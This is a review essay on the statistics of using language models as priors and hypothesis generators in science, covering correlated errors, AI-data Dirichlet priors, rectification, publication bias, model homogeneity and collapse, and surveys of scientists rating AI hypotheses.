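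Asking again does not remove an error like this. Zou and Liu found that errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased prompts and models from two companies. If K equally good answers have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 20 answers and a correlation of 0.95, this comes to 1.05, and AutoElicit's 100 rephrasings would be worth no more. AutoElicit at least averages the distributions, which keeps the prior wide. Other schemes multiply them together as if each came from a separate expert. With 20 answers, this divides the stated standard deviation by about 4.5 while the error hardly changes.

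Two methods can limit the damage. An analyst can keep the model's guesses but estimate the width τ from the data, so that the prior widens and loses influence when the data lie far from the guesses. In the humidity prediction problem, this cut the increase in error from 17.5 to 4.3 per cent. The analyst can also mix the model's prior with a weak one centred on zero and give more weight to whichever predicts the data better. In Zou and Liu's external tests, the mixture's error was never more than 7.5 per cent above that of the better prior. Both methods lose some of the benefit when the model is right, which seems acceptable given how modest the benefit was.

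### Priors made of artificial data

O'Hagan and Ročková (2025), in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference*, take the second approach and have a model generate data. In one example, they gave GPT-4o the symptoms of patients with skin disease and asked for the probability of each of six diagnoses. The resulting artificial cases then joined the real ones in the analysis, with a reduced weight. Formally, the prior is a Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over whole distributions:

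F ~ DP(α, F_AI)

F is the unknown distribution that the real data come from, in this case the way symptoms and diagnoses go together among all patients. The sign ~ means "is drawn from". F_AI is the distribution of the model's artificial data, and the process is centred on it. The concentration α sets how closely F is likely to resemble F_AI. After n real observations, the centre moves to

α/(α + n) × F_AI + n/(α + n) × F_n

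where F_n is the distribution of the real data in the sample. The artificial data therefore count for as much as α real observations, however many artificial cases the model generates.

A computer finds the posterior for an average or a regression coefficient by giving every real and artificial case a random weight, calculating the quantity from the weighted cases, and repeating this many times with new weights. The distribution of the results is the posterior. This method works for almost any quantity that can be calculated from data, including the predictions of a neural network.

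In the skin-disease example, with 58 diagnosed patients, α = 1 worked best, making diagnosis about 5 per cent more accurate than with the real cases alone. GPT-4o by itself was right about 60 per cent of the time. When α was above 10, GPT-4o's cases made diagnosis less accurate than with the real cases alone.

Choosing α is harder when nobody knows the right answer. O'Hagan and Ročková illustrate this with the share of galaxies that have spiral arms, about 26 per cent in a collection that volunteers had classified by eye. They combined 1,000 of the volunteers' labels with labels from an image-recognition model. Their 90 per cent intervals contained the true share at least 90 per cent of the time until α exceeded about 200, but finding that limit required knowing the true share. Two rules that need only the available data gave values of 753 and 783, nearly four times as high.

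### What a biased model does to an average

Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, work out how far a model's systematic errors carry over into the result. For an average, with g = α/n, their result reduces to

bias = g/(1 + g) × (model mean − true mean)

Suppose the true mean is 10, and 100 real observations have a mean of exactly 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The model's data have the same standard deviation but a mean of 12. With α = 100, g is 1 and the estimate is 11, halfway between the two means. The combined data have a variance of 26, of which 25 comes from the spread within each set and 1 from the gap between them. They count as 200 observations, so the standard error is √(26/200), or about 0.36, and the 95 per cent interval is 11 ± 0.7. The table gives the results for other values of α.

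| α | Estimate | 95 per cent interval | Contains the true mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real data only) | 10.00 | 9.0 to 11.0 | Yes |
| 10 | 10.18 | 9.2 to 11.1 | Yes |
| 100 | 11.00 | 10.3 to 11.7 | No |
| 1,000 | 11.82 | 11.5 to 12.1 | No |

At α = 100, the interval is narrower than the real data alone would give, and it excludes the true value. At α = 10, the bias is only 0.18, but the prior barely narrows the interval, so it helps little. Collecting more data helps only if α stays fixed. If the analyst raises α in proportion to n, the estimate stays at 11, and with 10,000 observations the interval would be 10.9 to 11.1.

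An attentive analyst would notice the problem here, because the model's mean is four standard errors from the real data's mean. With ten observations, the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A prior's errors are therefore hardest to detect in small samples, which is also when a prior can help most.

Choi and O'Hagan got similar results with real data. They set g to 1 and calculated 90 per cent intervals for the 25th percentile of gene activity in a large set of yeast sequences and for the relation between age and income in Californian census data. In 100 repetitions, the intervals for gene activity never contained the true value, and those for age and income contained it 6 per cent of the time.

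### Correcting the model with labelled data

Their remedy, rectification, is to correct the model's data before using them as a prior. The analyst needs some labelled cases, which have both a model prediction and a measured value. The simplest correction shifts every prediction by the average error, which in the example above means subtracting 2. For a single outcome, Choi and O'Hagan usually use quantile mapping, which replaces each prediction with the measured value at the same percentile. A prediction at the 25th percentile of the model's predictions, for example, becomes the 25th percentile of the measured values.

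Quantile mapping raised the share of intervals that contained the true value from 0 to 90 per cent for the genes and from 6 to 89 per cent for the incomes. The corrected intervals were wider, about twice as wide for the genes, so much of the original precision had been false. For the skin-disease problem, Choi and O'Hagan this time used GPT-5.5 and a correction designed for probabilities. The rectified prior raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while the raw prior raised it by 1.5 at most. The rectified prior also helped at every strength they tried, which makes the choice of α less critical.

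However, a correction can't create information. Suppose the analyst in the example shifts the model's data to match the mean of her 100 observations, then combines them with the same observations at α = 100. The shifted data add no information about the mean, but the interval shrinks as if she had 200 observations. Intervals made this way would contain the true mean about 83 per cent of the time instead of 95. Choi and O'Hagan had this problem when they used the whole labelled sample both to match averages and to do the analysis. Their 90 per cent intervals contained the true value only 62 per cent of the time in both experiments. Splitting the sample in two, or refitting the correction on random resamples, raised this to between 74 and 85 per cent. Any real gain has to come from the unlabelled cases, where the model's predictions use the features of each case.

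Quantile mapping handles only one outcome at a time and can't repair a model that puts cases in the wrong order. It also needs labelled cases that resemble the ones under study. If the labels have the same bias as the model, the correction will leave that bias in place. A laboratory with a new hypothesis may have no labelled cases.

### When the model has already learned from the data

The same false precision arises if the model learned from the data that the analyst now combines with its prior. O'Hagan and Ročková assume that the model's training data are different from the study's. Suppose that the true mean is 10 but the 100 observations have a mean of 10.9 by chance. On their own, the observations give an interval of 9.9 to 11.9, which contains the true mean. A model that has learned the published result also generates data with a mean of 10.9. At α = 100 the interval becomes 10.2 to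 11.6, which excludes the true mean, because the analysis counts the same data twice. Comparing the prior with the data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two agree, and rectification would correct nothing for the same reason.

This can happen even if the model hasn't memorised individual records, because it could pick up the result from the paper's abstract or from a review that includes the study. Learning from earlier, separate studies is harmless, since a prior is meant to reflect that evidence. The analyst therefore needs to know which studies the model learned from, but for most commercial models she can't find out. The safest course is to obtain the prior before the results exist, or to use a model whose training ended before then.

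In several of the experiments on elicited priors, the models may have recalled the datasets rather than reasoned about the problems. Riegler and colleagues used well-known public datasets and did not test for memorisation. Capstick and colleagues tested for it and also used a private dataset, which is a stronger safeguard. When Zou and Liu hid the names of the features, the models guessed values at or near zero. The benefit therefore came from the names, but a model could use a name either to reason about a problem or to recall a dataset.

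To separate the two, Zou and Liu collected 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026, too recent to be in the model's training data. With 20 sales as training data, the model's prior still reduced prediction error by 5.8 per cent compared with the best standard prior, but the advantage was gone at 100 sales. They also built three problems from formulas in physics and economics, such as the drop in pressure along a pipe, and did not give the model the formulas. The model gave the correct direction for every real effect and exactly zero for every irrelevant variable, but its effect sizes were inaccurate. So double counting doesn't explain all of the benefit, though it could still affect any study whose data were public before the model's training ended.

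### One black hole, four priors

Analysts can check how much a result depends on the prior by rerunning the analysis with a different one. Astronomers have done this with generative models that learn from images. In 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio telescopes, produced the first picture of a black hole, the one at the centre of the galaxy M87. Each pair of telescopes measures one component of the image, and there were so few pairs that infinitely many images would fit the measurements. Astronomers therefore need a prior over images to choose between them.

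There are no direct photographs of black holes for a model to learn this prior from. In *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\*, under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors*, Feng, Bouman and Freeman (2024) instead trained a diffusion model, the type of program behind many image generators, on each of four collections: everyday photographs of things like aeroplanes and dogs, two kinds of simulated black hole, and celebrity faces. They used each trained model as a prior by calculating roughly how probable it made any given image. They then reconstructed the black hole four times from the same measurements, once with each prior.

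The four sets of images looked very different, but all had a ring that was brighter on one side. Nothing in the faces or the everyday photographs suggests a ring, so this is strong evidence that the ring comes from the measurements. Details that change with the prior are less trustworthy. However, Feng and colleagues trained all four priors on compact, centred images, so the agreement between them is not evidence that the source is compact.

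This comparison is informative because Feng and colleagues chose the training images and knew how the four collections differed. Repeating an analysis with priors from three commercial language models would be a weaker test, since all three might make nearly the same errors. The analyst would learn more by adding a prior centred on zero and another from a colleague who doubts the hypothesis.

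## How a model comes to favour some hypotheses over others

People shape a language model's leanings less directly than the astronomers shaped their four priors by picking the training pictures. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that a model asked for a solid that conducts lithium ions well enough to replace the liquid in a battery may keep suggesting a few well-studied families of material, such as lithium garnets. This would be a prior in the loose sense, and it might arise because chemists have published mostly on garnets or because the people who rated the model's answers liked familiar ones. The table lists the stages of prior formation, meaning everything that gives a model its leanings.

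| Stage | Possible distortion | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Research and publication | Failures go unrecorded | The laboratories concerned; others only where researchers register studies in advance |
| Choice of corpus | Some journals and fields are missing or rare | The developer; anyone, if the corpus is public |
| Pretraining | Rare ideas become rarer | Anyone with the model as it was before post-training |
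| Post-training | Familiar or agreeable answers crowd out others | The developer; outsiders, if the data and both versions of the model are public |
| Retrieval | Searches favour papers that support the idea | The user, if the system logs its searches |
| Ranking | The judge has a taste for one kind of idea | The user, if the system keeps the discarded candidates |
| Prompt | Wording shifts the answer | The user, except for instructions that the developer adds |

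### What gets published and collected

Scientists are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect than experiments that find none, which is known as the file-drawer problem. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study that covered both published and unpublished social-science experiments. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, and 40 points more likely to publish them.

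Chauhan expresses the effect on the literature as a "null result gap":

Δ = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true

For psychology, Chauhan takes the first share to be about 92 per cent. For the second, Chauhan uses the 36 per cent of 100 studies that held up when other researchers repeated them, so the gap is 0.56. Chauhan accepts that this figure is rough, because a repeat can miss a real effect.

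A model could learn from failed experiments. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes work by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a model on chemists' unpublished failed attempts at synthesis. The model chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenites than experienced chemists did. A language model trained on journals would have had few of those failures in its training data.

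Developers then choose which texts go into the corpus, within the limits of copyright. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Slop Risks Future Discovery* notes that commercial publishers now sell bundles of scientific content for training. The physics and computing papers on the preprint server arXiv are free to read, and their full text is a standard part of training corpora. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested hypotheses from 26 models and avoided arXiv papers, partly because the models were more likely to have memorised them.

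Bao and colleagues also used a public corpus, Dolma, to check whether scientists had rated the models' hypotheses lowest in the social sciences because the models were trained on too little social science. A sample of Dolma covered the vocabulary of the social-science questions better than that of biology or chemistry. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the commercial models in the study were trained on corpora that outsiders can't see.

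### What training does with rare ideas

Pretraining trains a model to match the frequencies in its corpus. If one in a thousand texts about batteries favours some obscure material, a model that matched the corpus perfectly would favour it about as often. A real model has limited capacity and may learn rare patterns badly. Bao and colleagues suggest this is one reason models so seldom predict that an expected effect is absent. Models without post-training did not consistently make such predictions more often, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the corpus or pretraining.

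Post-training can narrow the range further. People who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias. Suppose that before post-training a model would suggest three materials with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If the raters' preference in effect squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, they become 78, 20 and 2 per cent. A chemist who asks ten times then has an 80 per cent chance of never seeing the third material, up from 35 per cent, even though no rater has said that it is a bad material.

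Real models can narrow much more than this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to pick at random from equally likely options gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls, although they could describe the correct distribution. Comparing models before and after post-training suggested that post-training was the cause. Asking a model for a list of hypotheses with probabilities may therefore reveal more of what it has learned than asking for one hypothesis many times.

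Outsiders can occasionally trace a model's habit to its source. Some models repeatedly write stories about a lighthouse and a man called Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced this to 3,053 stories in one model's post-training data, which they could do because the data were public. A few thousand examples could presumably also lead a model to favour one kind of hypothesis.

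Post-training also changes how likely a model says things are. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that, say, a student passes an exam and, separately, that the student doesn't. Their score is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Fourteen models had positive scores, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimism. The name is doubtful because a positive score means only that the two answers add up to more than 100. A model that overrates whatever outcome the question mentions would also get a positive score, while a model that gave 90 and 10 for an even chance would score zero.

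The test is better evidence that post-training changes such judgments and that developers' methods differ. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models with their versions from before post-training. After post-training, the score fell by 6 to 16 points in all five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four from Meta's Llama family.

Raters may also reward a model for agreeing with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. A scientist who mentions a favourite hypothesis might then hear that it is promising. Cho and Koshiyama found little sign of flattery in the two models they tested, whose scores moved by less than 2 points when they changed "a person" to "you" or "your friend". But their scenarios were about everyday plans and policies, and people are probably more attached to their own theories.

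### Retrieval, ranking and wording

Many research agents search the literature before they answer. Chauhan points out that a query phrased as a hypothesis resembles the abstracts of papers that support it, and that authors often leave negative findings out of titles, abstracts and keywords. Psychologists published many experiments on "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control drains it, before a large multi-laboratory study in 2016 found little support for the effect. An agent that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose a research programme on an effect that may not exist.

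This is a scenario, not something Chauhan observed. Chauhan also estimates that retrieval, writing and automated ranking together multiply the bias towards positive results by about 2.2 (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2). The three factors are guesses informed by studies of other tasks, so their product is also an illustration. Retrieval, at least, is fairly easy to check when the search results are still available, as they are for Robin's first successful drug.

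Using a language model to rank hypotheses adds that model's preferences to the selection. Bao and colleagues had language models rate hypotheses for novelty on a nine-point scale, mixing hypotheses from scientists' own papers with ones that models had generated from the same puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the scientists' 4.36, while DeepSeek-R1 gave them 7.30 and 6.20 respectively. Scientists' ratings did not support this preference. A tournament judged by such a model would tend to promote the kind of ideas that models write.

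*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) does not necessarily contradict this, because it compared models only with each other. Five models predicted how well various ideas would work, and a model rated its own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other four models rated them. If all five overrated machine-written ideas equally, this comparison would not show it.

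More elaborate ranking can't add ideas that no model proposed, because agents that criticise and rerank hypotheses only reorder what the underlying model has already produced, as *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out. Choosing what to rank hypotheses by is another problem. Khosrowi observes that a system trained to predict what people will publish learns who knows whom and who has funding. Its developers may then present its predictions as recommendations, even though a project that is likely to be published isn't necessarily a good one.

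The user's wording is the last influence on the model's answer, and it can have a large effect. In Cho and Koshiyama's test, replacing a sentence of unfavourable background with a favourable one raised GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 points and Claude Sonnet's by about 26. Some of that increase is reasonable, because a founder with ten years' experience is more likely to succeed than a beginner. When the scenario stated the actual base rate, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared. A scientist who knows how often similar hypotheses have succeeded should therefore include that figure in the prompt.

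### Are models too optimistic about hypotheses?

If models simply absorbed the literature's bias, they would predict success for too many hypotheses. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes testing this directly by having models predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials from what was known when the trials began. The paper expects the models to be too optimistic about the trials that failed, but it reports no results.

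The closest existing test, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The models were shown up to 16 results from related experiments and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was right. Their score was the average of (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the direct experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't.

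Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not score significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 per cent. Given one good and one bad hypothesis, they ranked the good one higher about three times in four. But their stated probabilities were too low overall, and they changed them too much after each new result.

The low probabilities may have been partly reasonable. Igoe and colleagues had balanced the set so that half the hypotheses were right, but the share may well be much lower among all possible pairs of drugs and genes. Telling the models to start from 50 per cent made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but made their ranking of the hypotheses worse.

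A learned prior can also be accurate. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked how large the effects would be. The results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models' 80 per cent ranges also contained about 80 per cent of the results, unlike the ranges in the elicitation studies above, which were poorly calibrated. All of these studies had led to public papers, so the test doesn't cover trials whose results were never made public. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a biased literature makes every model too optimistic. The literature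 is biased, but how much this affects a model's judgment has to be measured for each model and field.

### Why different models share leanings

A laboratory might hope to escape one model's leanings by asking several. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how different models' answers are. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. Another program turned each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers with embeddings a and b is

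cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. When asked for a metaphor about time, models from many companies wrote that time is a river. Random pairs of answers had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of these pairs were answers to different requests, and Jiang and colleagues say the figure is not a fair baseline.

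Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them were above 0.8. Much of the original similarity therefore came from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Without answers from people, though, nobody can say whether models are unusually alike, since people have long used metaphors such as "time is a river" too.

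Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that wording helps somewhat. Asking for an unusual metaphor cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* applies a similar test to science. Twelve models from four companies were given 50 papers on materials and 52 on biology, and proposed ten new hypotheses for each. On the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Using more models increased the variety of ideas only a little. By a measure of how many distinct ideas a set contains, ten hypotheses on materials from one model counted as 2.9 ideas, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6. For biology,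 the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

These figures don't show that ten scientists would have differed more. Bao and colleagues did compare models with people, and found that models which reason at length before answering produced hypotheses about as diverse as the authors' own. Hypotheses from models without such reasoning were more alike.

Shared errors matter more than shared ideas, since models could agree because they are right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were known by the time of the study. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But some of this could come from the questions. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, explains why. Two independent models that are each right 75 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions should agree on

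0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 per cent

of them. Now suppose that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that on the other half both guess. Each is still right 75 per cent of the time, but they agree on 75 per cent of the questions, without having any leaning in common. A claim that models agree too much therefore depends on what one counts as normal agreement.

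Models from different companies could plausibly share real leanings for several reasons. Companies train on much of the same internet text and use similar post-training. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, a 2026 study of models' knowledge of writing systems, found that four model families differed in which scripts they had good knowledge of but made errors about the same features, which suggests that the shared training text is a cause. Companies also train models on the output of other models, which can pass on a leaning that isn't visible in any single answer. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open because the companies have not published the details of their training, but they found that the programs used to score answers in post-training match human ratings less well when people disagree. If several companies' scoring programs give the highest score to the same one of several good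 answers, their models will drift towards it.

### When AI-written papers become training data

Papers written with these models enter the literature, and later models learn from them. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the danger with a die. Roll a fair die ten times, and there is a 16 per cent chance that no 2 comes up. If someone then reweights the die to match the ten rolls, it will never show a 2 again. In general, a type of idea that makes up a share p of the texts is missing from a sample of n texts with probability

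(1 − p)ⁿ

An idea that appears in one text out of a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from a random sample of a thousand texts. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, the loss is permanent, and each generation loses more ideas.

In the best-known experiments, by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, models trained on other models' output lost the rare parts of the original distribution, an effect called model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides sampling: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best version of the model. These errors also add up over generations.

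A developer would not normally throw away all the human texts, however. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who avoided collapse by adding artificial data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. The 2 then stays in the corpus even if some generations miss it. This protection may weaken with time, because if each of nine generations adds as much text as there was at the start, the original text makes up only a tenth of the total. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes an unresolved dispute. Some researchers have proved that training stays stable if the share of real data is high enough, while others argue that mixing still causes collapse or that accumulation only delays it.

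In the scientific literature, unlike in these experiments, people and instruments can intervene between one generation and the next. A paper that reports a real measurement adds new information to the corpus even if a model wrote it. Experimental tests can also filter out false claims. The share of claims with independent evidence therefore matters more than the share of text written by AI.

Filtering can also do harm if it selects for the wrong thing. Random sampling might lose any rare idea, whereas journals that prefer positive results would remove failures in every generation. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, worry that machines will quickly produce false results, which referees will review badly and later models will learn as facts. They call this "mediocrity collapse" and want someone to monitor where training data come from. No one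 has measured this in the scientific literature as Shumailov and colleagues measured collapse in models. Retrieval could start a similar loop sooner, because an agent can find and reuse a machine-written paper the day it appears, without retraining.

### How scientists come by their own priors

Scientists' priors also come from what they read and who trains them. A doctoral student reads the same literature as a model, then works for a supervisor who, like a model's raters, prefers some ideas to others. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to pursue a machine's hypothesis if it resembled their own work, even though they considered such hypotheses less novel. Whole fields can share a prior. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that crystallographers thought impossible. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*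 argues that a model trained on the literature would probably have dismissed it, but crystallographers were also hostile to it for several years.

Scientists learn from things that a corpus leaves out. A chemist who makes garnets knows which published recipes produce impurities, and may have heard which materials other groups gave up on without publishing. Scientists also differ from one another, because they trained in different laboratories and saw different experiments fail. A scientist who is wrong can expect a rival to try to show it, but this works only if the rival doesn't have the same leaning. A second model may well have the same leaning as the first.

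However, a model's priors are easier to experiment on than a person's. Cho and Koshiyama could ask a model the same question repeatedly, changing one sentence, whereas a person would remember the earlier versions. Developers can also retrain a model. Igoe and colleagues trained a small open model on tens of thousands of biological hypotheses with known answers, and its probabilities became more accurate than those of much larger commercial models. When they left one of the three fields out of training, the model's probabilities for that field were still on about the right scale, but it was much worse at distinguishing correct hypotheses from incorrect ones.

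## How AI-generated hypotheses compare with those of scientists

Igoe and colleagues could score their models' probabilities because laboratories had already tested the hypotheses. New hypotheses haven't been tested yet, so in most comparisons between AI systems and scientists, experts judge how good the ideas look. In a few studies, researchers have carried out the ideas, and in a few others they have tested whether a hypothesis was true. An idea that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

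### How the ideas look to experts

An early survey of this kind used SciMuse, a program by Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn, the physicist who wrote Melvin. SciMuse mapped the links between concepts in published papers, and a language model used these links to write proposals for joint projects. In 2024, 110 research group leaders rated how interesting they found about 4,400 of the proposals. They did not rate any proposals from human colleagues for comparison, and the ratings did not measure whether the projects would succeed.

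Bao and colleagues ran a much larger survey and put the questions to the people who knew each problem best. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, its background and the authors' hypotheses. The team discarded cases where the background was too close to the authors' wording, then gave the remaining puzzles to 26 models. Each model had to propose as many hypotheses as the authors had.

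Each paper's authors then received five of the AI hypotheses about their own puzzle. They rated each one for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. Excluding careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

The hypotheses got middling marks on average. It's hard to say how good that is, because the authors didn't rate their own hypotheses in the same way. The survey therefore can't tell us whether scientists' ideas would have scored higher. It is more informative about which AI hypotheses a scientist would take up. When the same scientist rated several hypotheses, differences in willingness followed roughly

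willingness = 0.31 × probability + 0.13 × feasibility + 0.12 × novelty

where each term is the difference from that scientist's average rating. If one hypothesis seems two points more novel than another but one point less likely to be true, the scientist will be slightly less willing to pursue it, since 0.24 − 0.31 = −0.07. This could be sensible caution, because failed experiments cost money. The weight on probability was higher in biology and medicine, at about 0.33, than in the social sciences, at 0.27. But it also means that an unusual hypothesis on a model's list may go no further, even when the model has managed to propose one.

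Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses than junior colleagues who rated them just as highly. Between the least and most cited scientists, willingness fell by 0.51 points in the social sciences, but by only 0.12 in medicine, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.06 in biology. Everyone in the survey knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so some of the reluctance may be about AI rather than the ideas. Senior scientists might also be just as reluctant to take up a colleague's suggestion, but the survey didn't measure this.

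Social scientists gave the hypotheses the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, though the differences between fields were small. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse in fields with many competing theories, where there is no standard answer to converge on. Social scientists may instead be harsher raters.

### Null hypotheses and variety

In the survey, models differed most clearly from scientists in how often they proposed substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an effect others expect is absent, for example that a popular teaching method makes no difference to exam results. Scientists proposed one in only 0.8 per cent of papers, but every model proposed them much less often. Research agents that could search the web did no better. In 90.6 per cent of the papers where scientists had proposed a null, none of the models did.

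The authors had the advantage of knowing their field, and they often had preliminary results. They also wrote their preprints after doing the studies, so some of their "hypotheses" may describe what they had already found. The gap remained when Bao and colleagues also gave the models the papers' introductions, and when they used journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint. These checks rule out some explanations, but the models still lacked the authors' experience and unpublished data. The comparison is therefore good evidence that models rarely offer this kind of hypothesis, but weaker evidence that scientists are better at foreseeing when an effect will be absent.

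Even with a shortage of null hypotheses, science can still find that something doesn't work. The physicians who tested fish oil expected it to help, but their trial could have come out negative. However, studies that begin with doubt about an accepted claim might disappear. Such studies can matter a great deal, as the large test of ego depletion did, and a scientist who relies on a model for ideas would have to think of them herself. Asking the model directly for reasons an effect might be absent could help, although Bao and colleagues doubt that prompting alone will be enough.

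On variety, the models did better. As mentioned above, those that reason at length before answering produced hypotheses about as diverse as the authors' own. The way Bao and colleagues measured this also meets part of the objection that Schaeffer and colleagues raised about the Artificial Hivemind study, where answers could look alike just because they answered the same request. For each hypothesis, the team calculated

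d = e(hypothesis) − e(puzzle and background)

where e is the embedding, and then measured how widely the d's were spread. Subtracting the puzzle removes much of what all the answers to it have in common. On one version of the measure, the reasoning models had a spread of 0.15 and the others 0.09. A wide spread doesn't mean that the ideas are good, of course, since bad ideas can be very varied too.

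### AI systems as judges of ideas

If experts are too slow to rate thousands of hypotheses, a laboratory might ask a language model to do it. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and rating scale that the scientists had used. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on novelty, feasibility or probability. At 0.35, one set of ratings accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the other. The models placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while scientists gave weak ideas low marks. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

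Asking for scores is part of the problem. When the models instead chose the better of two hypotheses, their choices matched the scientists' 53 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But their choices changed when the team rephrased the question without changing its meaning.

People also disagree about ideas. Bao and colleagues looked at reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better about 61 per cent of the time. The best model in the direct comparisons was close to that level. But the reviewers were judging whole papers, mostly with results in them, so we don't know how often a second expert would have agreed with the scientists in the survey. Without that figure, a correlation of 0.35 is hard to interpret. The models may have poor judgement, or one scientist's taste may be hard for anyone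 to predict.

Training a model on the scientists' ratings improved the agreement. The team used a Bradley–Terry model, in which each hypothesis has a score r and

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted probability that a scientist will choose hypothesis A over hypothesis B is 50 per cent when their scores are equal, and it rises towards 100 as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices that scientists made. On pairs not used in training, a version trained only on biology matched the scientist's choice of the more novel hypothesis 69 per cent of the time, and of the more probable one 67 per cent of the time. So a small open model can learn something about scientists' taste that much larger general models had not learned. But it learns only their taste, so if biologists wrongly dismiss some type of hypothesis, a model trained this way will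 give it low scores too.

The survey also has limits that affect all of these results. It used a single round of generation, whereas a scientist working with a model would normally ask for changes. It tested only general-purpose models, not specialised research systems. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which are well behind the models of late 2026. Newer models may propose more nulls or judge ideas better, but the survey would have to be repeated to find out.

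### Signs in the published literature

If scientists adopted the models' habits, null statements might become rarer in print. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of nearly 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with a null statement had been rising, perhaps because of efforts to make science more open about failures. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that share fell sharply in both fields, and fell more in medicine, where scientists use more AI. The average topic of papers in both fields also began to shift faster.

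The timing fits the idea that AI is responsible, but much else changed after 2022, and the analysis doesn't identify which researchers used a language model. A null statement in an abstract may also be a result, an expectation or a stock phrase, and people who read a sample couldn't reliably tell which. Larger datasets could have produced the same trend, because with enough data even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant. The team did rule out the possibility that polishing text with a language model changes the proportion of null statements, which stayed the same when a model polished 100,000 abstracts from 2019.

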